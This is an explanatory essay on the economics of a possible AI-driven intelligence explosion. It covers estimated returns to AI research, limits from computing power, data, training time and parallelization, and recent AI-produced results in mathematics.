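Even with r at 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in ten months. By Forethought's rough comparison, that is about as much as the best AI systems improved in a recent year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. So progress can be fast when r is below one, although the burst does not sustain itself. If r is above one, it cannot stay there forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Nobody knows how far above human ability that limit lies.

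### What r has been so far

Nobody has measured r for research done entirely by AI. The existing estimates are based on research by people and compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made this comparison for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. Forethought also cites central estimates for software outside modern AI models, from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

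Chan and colleagues use the averages for the three AI fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how fast an acceleration could be. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. The growth rate is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

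4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, software would improve as much in five weeks as it does in a year today.

This timing depends on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher gets more done when there are more of them. Economists usually assume that λ is at most one. If r stays the same, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster when λ is one, and about 44 months when λ is one half.

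The 17-month calculation also starts at today's pace, though millions of new researchers would presumably raise the pace at once. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the further tenfold speed-up would take less than four months.

However, the calculation covers only software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain today's pace, and a tenfold speed-up in software would make AI progress five times faster overall.

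### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

Researchers got far more computing power while they were improving AI software, and the estimates cannot cleanly separate the two. More chips let them run more and larger experiments. If that is why they found so many improvements, the same researchers would find fewer with a fixed number of chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input at OpenAI and researchers' labour for one-third. In the standard case, where labour can partly make up for missing computing power (an elasticity of substitution of one), a 1% larger AI workforce on the same chips raises total research input by only about a third of 1%. Their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold.

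Some algorithmic improvements also depend on having more computing power. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, gives large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in little ones. Much past progress may have consisted of finding methods that suited each new scale of computing, and there would be no new scales if the supply of chips were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once they are too advanced for the available computing power. AI could then keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable.

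They reply that companies looked for methods that work at large scale because those companies expected to have more chips. With no more chips coming, companies would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record cannot show how well that search would go, because no leading company has had to rely on it.

Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, leaving out gains from later training and better tools. They also generally measure how much computing power AI needs to reach a given performance, so they may miss the value of abilities that no earlier system had with any amount of computing power. Forethought thinks each of these omissions could plausibly double r. Its best guess was 1 to 4 with growing computing power, which it lowered to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed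 stock of chips. These adjustments are judgements, but even Forethought, which takes an intelligence explosion seriously, gives a range that extends well to both sides of the threshold.

Papers are also a poor measure of effort. Language models have benefited from ideas in computer vision, for example, so counting only language papers leaves out some of the research behind them. The true r is higher if the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year on a logarithmic scale and combined inputs at about 1.15, which puts r at about 0.96 before any correction for fixed chips.

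On this evidence, r above one is plausible but far from established. The estimates share much of their data and method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. A more basic problem is that the equation comes from economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a hundredfold in a few years, and in the limit it implies, absurdly, that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress at once.

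### A test that companies could apply now

The condition r > 1 covers the case where AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, which can apply while people still do part of it. In their model, better algorithms change how easy it is to find the next improvement, and they also make AI more capable, which helps with the search.

The model measures each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

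direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on progress) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, so a 1 percent improvement in algorithms lets researchers make 0.4 percent more absolute progress per month. To keep the growth rate steady, they would need to make 1 percent more, because growth is measured as a percentage of a level that is now 1 percent higher. The loop through AI capability therefore has to contribute at least the other 0.6. In the special case where AI does all the research and the workforce grows in proportion to A, the direct effect is 1 − β, the loop contributes λ, and the condition reduces to r > 1.

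The paper rewrites this test as three numbers whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research effort, which the paper sets at one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with better algorithms. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper assumes that an equally large gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. For the product to exceed one, each point, roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must raise productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

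They then compare this threshold with the productivity gains Anthropic's staff report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has multiplied productivity by four since then, each point has added about 9 percent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The authors conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, and think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

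The 9 percent is an average for the whole period, and the gain per point has probably risen. Anthropic's staff reported a later doubling of their output between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the threshold if the two models were less than about five points apart. But the gain in research productivity is probably smaller than the gain in output that staff report.

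The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that total software progress, including improvements made after pre-training, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the return to research effort and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent already exceeds. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is achieving less and the threshold is higher.

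In a note published by METR, two of the authors describe the calibration as a very loose first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for judging whether acceleration has begun.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration, either. AI might improve only some parts of model training. If two necessary processes use equal amounts of computing power, eliminating one's use entirely would only halve the total. Progress would surge while AI improved the easier process, then slow until AI could improve the other too.

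### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most estimates of r treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If so, running more copies of a model is different from having a better one, and a single value of r can be misleading.

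Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of them essential. Capability, or the task automation share, is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on them per unit of computing power. Doing the same task better counts as greater efficiency, because Tadepalli treats quality and computing power used as interchangeable within a task.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck, even after people move to them. If research effort with people alone is 1, the ceiling is

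1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort only about sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks. If it can do 90 percent of them, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Extending AI to more tasks can therefore matter far more than making it cheaper at the tasks it already does.

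If only capability improves, AI can do a growing share of the tasks, but the same chips supply no more labour. A company with enough computing power for the equivalent of 10,000 researchers has to spread them across more kinds of work. That helps for a while, but research keeps getting harder and the workforce does not grow. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research, and very fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other.

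Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each. The computing needed to reach a given performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07, which is barely enough for acceleration.

The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45. To derive this figure, Tadepalli infers from METR's time horizons and task lengths that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that AI still cannot do. Tadepalli counts only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more computing power. The calculation uses a doubling time of 131 days. METR's latest figure is shorter and would raise the return further.

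Both returns are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37 percent, only efficiency did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent. The author cautions against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

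A better measure of how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would reduce the uncertainty most. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for this rate produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

The finding that capability is improving fast enough is more doubtful than the numbers make it look. In the model, task length alone determines what AI can do, so an AI with a time horizon of a month can do every task shorter than that. If AI still can't make a few short but essential judgements, such as which research direction to choose, the automated share will rise more slowly than time horizons imply, and capability could be the binding constraint after all.

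### How long each round takes

When r is greater than one, the equation for full automation implies that the software improves faster and faster until it becomes infinitely good by a fixed date. In Forethought's example with the papers, that date comes eight months after the start, because successive doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to eight. Nobody expects this to happen literally, but the shape of the curve affects forecasts of how sudden an acceleration would be.

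In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the problem to an assumption that improvements feed back continuously. In practice AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the improved AI can help with the next change. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still be far faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes three months, and successive rounds make AI 2, 4, 8 and 16 times better. AI would be 1,024 times better after a year and, if the pattern continued, about 69 billion times better after two years.

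Growth becomes infinite only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a limited time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the rounds instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never becomes infinite.

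Ord thinks rounds of improvement are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Improving the tools around a model can take seconds, but those improvements probably run out if the model itself stays the same. Better pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Progress could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the rounds, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the rounds can get no shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit.

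This makes an intelligence explosion in the strictest sense, meaning infinite capability in finite time, much harder to achieve than the simple equation implies. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a dangerous or transformative acceleration. As Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

It also limits what companies can learn from measuring their own progress. A value of r above one is evidence of acceleration today, but it doesn't show how long the acceleration will last, because r and the generation time can both change. Some measures could even become infinite without AI becoming all-powerful. For example, a system that never failed at the kinds of task in a test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea.

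In the 17-month example from Chan and colleagues, software would be doubling in about two weeks by the ninth doubling. The largest training runs can now take three months or more, so the example works only if those runs become much shorter or AI keeps improving substantially without them.

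## Computing power, data and time as limits on AI research

AI researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods, and each test requires chips, data to train the trial model, and time. If AI made research labour plentiful, any of these could become the bottleneck, and progress would then depend on how fast that input grew.

### Chips for experiments

The simplest equation for AI research has one input, researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add computing power as a second:

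dA/dt = θA^(1−β) F(K, L)^λ.

As before, A is the level of AI software, and θ only sets the scale. K is the computing power that a company uses for experiments, and L is its research labour. The function F combines the two into research effort, with an elasticity of substitution σ that measures how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Once AI can replace human researchers completely, labour becomes

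L = H + AM/c,

where H is the human staff, M is the computing power set aside for running AI researchers, and c is how much each of them would need with software at its starting level. Better software raises L without limit. If the company gets no more chips, K stays where it is. The table gives the condition for an explosion in each case, with γ standing for the weight of computing power in research effort.

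| Elasticity between computing power and labour (σ) | Condition for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, which is the same as r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If the elasticity σ is exactly one and computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, an explosion requires r to exceed three. If σ is below one, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that research gets easier as software improves. In that case, human researchers alone would have been enough to cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, so whether an explosion can happen depends almost entirely on whether σ is above or below one.

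Labour can replace some computing power in AI research, because a company with more researchers can choose experiments more carefully and design them better. But somebody still has to test the ideas, and the decisive tests may require a lot of computing power however well people or machines choose them.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their research budgets between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more computing power per researcher when computing gets cheaper relative to wages:

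ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p the price of computing. If computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages and the company responds by using four times as much per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is one half. The companies responded strongly, and the estimate came out at 2.58.

Their second estimate uses a different unit. Researchers may learn little from tests much smaller than the company's best models, and those models have grown enormously. In that case the useful input is not computing power but the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for,

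E = xK/T,

where T is the computing power that goes into training frontier models, and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. Computing got much cheaper over the decade, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, as they would if labour could not take its place. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

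The two estimates lead to very different results in practice. Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour by a thousand, its chips stay the same, and labour and computing power count equally.

| Elasticity (σ) | Source of the value | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Main estimate | about 330-fold |
| 0.89 | Main method with a different calculation of computing prices | about 16-fold |
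| 0 | Estimate for frontier experiments, rounded up from −0.10 | none |

The middle value, 0.89, comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. They describe its results as qualitatively similar to the main ones, which overstates the similarity, since 0.89 falls on the other side of one. Even with an elasticity below one, progress need not stop soon. At 0.89, the ceiling on research effort is about 325 times the starting level, and a company could accelerate dramatically before coming near it.

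### Why the company data cannot decide

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Their least reliable figures are for research computing power, which they could not observe. They assumed that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing in every year, based on a press report of that ratio at OpenAI in 2024.

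If the true ratio were higher but constant, the estimates of σ would not change. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one for frontier experiments could be badly wrong. A constant ratio means that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments each year, but the regression was meant to measure how companies adjusted that number. There is also good reason to doubt the assumed ratio of one to three. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one.

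One statistical argument for the pessimistic version is that adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression changed the answer completely. It should have made little difference if raw computing power were the right measure. But wages, staff, chips and training runs were all growing together in those years, and 27 observations are too few to separate them reliably.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and propose better tests. A company could randomly vary the labour and computing power it gives its teams and compare their progress, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

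### What small experiments can show

The main reply to the pessimistic version is that researchers don't have to test ideas at full scale. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power predicts the result at full scale, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods.

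A fixed improvement in extrapolating from small experiments raises the number of experiments only once, while labour keeps growing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it doesn't change the condition for an intelligence explosion. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, learning as much from a ten-thousandth of the computing power next year as from a thousandth this year. More efficient training isn't enough by itself either, because it improves the frontier model as much as the experiments meant to be informative about it.

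Small tests are more trustworthy if the best methods also perform well at small scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether this holds for the methods behind modern language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced components of a small modern model with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together with estimates from other research, the gains at small scale came to less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

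They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the advantage grew. For most changes it did not. The exception was the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they tested. If extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, their results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. Two changes whose value depends on scale, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, account for more than 10 of those doublings.

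This result is evidence against rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the size of the effect from an earlier version of the paper's figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as computing power grew, but it would have doubled every 13 months if every training run had been held at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

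However, a future company with a fixed stock of chips would work at a far larger scale, and nobody knows how many good methods remain to be found at that scale. Forethought argues that each increase in computing power may make new improvements possible, in which case a company that stopped adding chips today might still have many left to find. This is a reason not to rely on the historical rate, but it isn't evidence that the future rate will be higher.

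The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so the estimate for 2023 is a very long extrapolation and is sensitive to small errors in the measured trends. If the estimate is roughly right, experiments small enough for a university to run revealed the transformer's growing advantage.

Results from small models can also mislead researchers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule for balancing model size and training data, partly from models that were too small. Later research found the rule wrong, and companies changed the balance they used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the rule would have made a training run of typical size for a notable model in 2023 nearly four times less efficient. They also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers running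 small tests would miss such methods unless they also looked at how the results changed with model size.

### Data and feedback

Language models first learn from text that people have written. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 people will not add text to the internet fast enough to sustain today's pace of AI progress. Companies have also paid experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but experts may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are.

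In mathematics and programming, companies have found a way around the limit on data by having models generate their own. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. More computing power therefore produces more data. The method works only if some attempts succeed, and Forethought notes that it works much less well in small models. It also needs a quick and reliable check. In a field such as biology, the check may be an experiment that takes months and gives an ambiguous result.

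AI research tasks vary in how easily their results can be checked. An agent that rewrites a program to run faster can find out within minutes whether it succeeded. A new model design takes more computing power to check, because its value may only show in a large training run, and learning whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take much longer. Feedback on the most important decisions therefore uses chips and time, which may already be scarce. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. This could make AI very good at optimising existing methods but not equally good at finding new ones.

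The severity of the data shortage depends partly on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress attributed to algorithms is really progress in data, including better filtering of web text and the expensive material that companies use in later training. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, but they name better data as one possible source of the gains they could not explain. They cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, who found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency but claimed a tenfold gain for a new one. Filtering is probably a one-time improvement. Tasks with automatic checks are more promising because AI systems can help write them, which would make data part of the feedback loop in AI research instead of a limit on it.

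### Training runs that take months

During a training run of three months or more, a company's AI researchers are models from the previous generation. However many there are, they cannot use the new model until training is finished.

A company can get around the delay by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, either by training it further on particular skills or by giving it better tools. It can also shorten the training runs. On the same chips, a nine-day run uses a tenth as much computing as a 90-day run. According to the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues use between training computing and the Epoch Capabilities Index, this would lower the model's score by about 15 points, nearly the whole difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If algorithms became ten times more efficient, the company could make up for that loss and train a model as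 good as its last one in nine days, or one about 15 points better in 90 days.

Fast algorithmic progress would favour shorter training runs. Suppose a run takes 90 days with today's algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every month. A company that waits two months before starting needs only a quarter of that time, so it finishes on day 83, a week before a rival that started at once with the old algorithms. Long training runs are therefore a weaker obstacle than their current length suggests. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has direct evidence of how much workarounds like this can help.

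### Why a million researchers are not a million times faster

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. A model learns in steps that each build on the last, and a researcher often needs the result of one experiment before choosing the next. Adding researchers wouldn't allow these steps to happen at the same time.

A project that would take one researcher 100 days might include five days of steps that must be done in order and 95 days of work that any number of people can share. With N researchers, the project would take 5 + 95/N days.

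| Researchers | Days needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0001 | just under 20 |

Going from a thousand researchers to a million saves about two hours. This is another example of Amdahl's law, which *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies to science as a whole. If AI did 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, science would go only about 1.65 times as fast.

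Computer scientists have a standard reply, Gustafson's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes as scaling up the problem instead of shrinking the time. A million researchers could run thousands of projects side by side and keep the best results, so the world would get far more research done every five days. This works well for independent projects but badly when each discovery depends on the one before.

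In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell builds this limit into a model of growth. He explains that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, but making the same discovery twice adds nothing. Standard models allow for some duplication but still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

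In Trammell's model, useful research effort is either the total amount of labour and equipment or the amount that people or machines can usefully employ at once, whichever is smaller. The second amount depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology. One example is an accurate simulator of a factory, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Another is software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

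An r above one is then not enough by itself for an explosion. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual analysis still holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research might raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

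Copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results without years of education, so replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. But the copies also think alike, which is a serious weakness. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI systems to differ from one another more than people do, and each system could become a better researcher even if adding more of them stopped helping.

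Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. The objection is mainly to forecasts of when this will happen, because hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. An experiment could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

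### How fast computing capacity is growing

The stock of AI chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also finds that computing capacity at the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

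If experiments do limit AI research, its pace depends on these figures. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. If research effort could grow only as fast as chip capacity, which rose 2.6-fold in the latest year, algorithms would improve at close to their recent rate. Limited computing power would then keep progress from accelerating without slowing it sharply.

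Computing power limits research more if experiments have to grow with frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued while computing power for research grew 2.6-fold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run would fall by almost half each year. Training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips for ever, though, so this limit should eventually ease.

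The supply of AI labour is also growing faster than computing power in general. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. Companies will therefore have more and more AI researchers for each experiment they can run, and will find out whether thinking can replace experiments.

A lack of money may slow the growth in chips before any technical limit does. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter of that year, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. To keep expanding at that rate, the five companies together would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings. AI revenue could eventually pay for more chips, and faster economic growth would help, but spending on computing cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely.

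Electricity supply and local opposition can also limit computing power. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York State. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in three years. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world, cost about $35 billion, so the cancellations equal two to three sites of that size. That is enough to delay some companies but small compared with the industry's total spending.

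## Research outside AI, from proofs to physical experiments

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow AI capabilities, which are useful for improving AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop in AI research needs only narrow capabilities, so it could speed up without making AI any better at developing drugs or batteries.

In their model, broad capabilities accelerate only if

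strength of the AI research loop + change in pass-through > 1.

The strength of the loop is the percentage by which absolute progress in algorithms rises when algorithms get 1 percent better. Pass-through is the percentage gain in broad capabilities from the same improvement, and the second term is the percentage by which that improvement changes pass-through. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If each 1 percent improvement also lowers pass-through by 0.3 percent, the sum is only 0.9, and growth in broad capabilities slows even as progress in algorithms keeps speeding up.

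Pass-through could fall because good training data is scarcer for messy work than for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. In September 2026 they wrote that AI might then solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while messier fields moved slowly. But narrow progress could also spread. A system working only to raise test scores might discover how to make models learn from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost every field.

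### What better AI adds to a research budget

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) offers a way to compare fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He divides research into tasks and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if AI improved. The speedup depends on the share of tasks that AI and other machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

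That last factor is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones mostly sets it to one half, close to the median that Ahmadpoor and Jones found in 2019 across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They studied differences between the people in research teams, not between machines, so their estimate is only a rough guide to AI.

With an elasticity of one half, the arithmetic is fairly simple. Take the square root of what each task costs per unit of work, and add these up. If the laboratory divides its money well, its rate of progress is proportional to

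budget ÷ (sum of the square roots)².

The share of this sum that comes from each group of tasks also equals that group's share of the laboratory's spending. Suppose people account for two-thirds of spending and machines and other inputs for one-third, roughly the split in American research. If the machines and other inputs became infinitely productive, and so effectively free, two-thirds of the sum would remain, and progress would be 1 ÷ (2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast.

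Even this overstates what AI could do, because the non-labour third includes buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, making it infinitely productive at them speeds up progress by 44 percent. That would still raise TFP growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, and over 150 years living standards would rise nearly 50-fold instead of about 15-fold.

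Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes if machines start with half of all tasks and a third of spending.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines as productive as now | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
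| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | no limit |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. In this example, AI can't do that, no matter how brilliant it is, until it takes over slightly more than half of what researchers now do. Past that point, the more tasks it takes over, the less productive it has to be at them. It has to be about 100 times as productive if it takes over 60 percent of people's tasks, but only about ten times if it takes over 80 percent.

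The model holds the budget fixed, although companies would probably spend more on research if each dollar bought more progress. It also covers only the immediate speed-up, which fades if the remaining problems get harder. Still, it explains why the same AI could transform one field and barely change another. Thinking makes up nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, but much less of it in drug development or particle physics.

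### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI's mathematical ability was at about the level of contest problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. On May 20 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, though mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks.

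By early August, OpenAI's model Astra had solved ten major problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One concerned repeated quantum games. Yuen (2026) recalled spending a couple of years on it in graduate school in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success.

Two months later it released 722 manuscripts at once. They fell into 372 groups of related results and covered 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. The manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations. It says that finding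 values that satisfy even 1 percent is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast method exists.

OpenAI used a general model rather than one built for mathematics. Aaronson reports that it tried about 4,000 problems and spent an average of three hours of heavy computing on each one it solved. It solved roughly a tenth of them, although many had occupied whole research communities for years. In November, less than a year after Litt's remark about contest problems, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

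Three days after that proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, a combination that researchers had sought for decades. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI, and that their role was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

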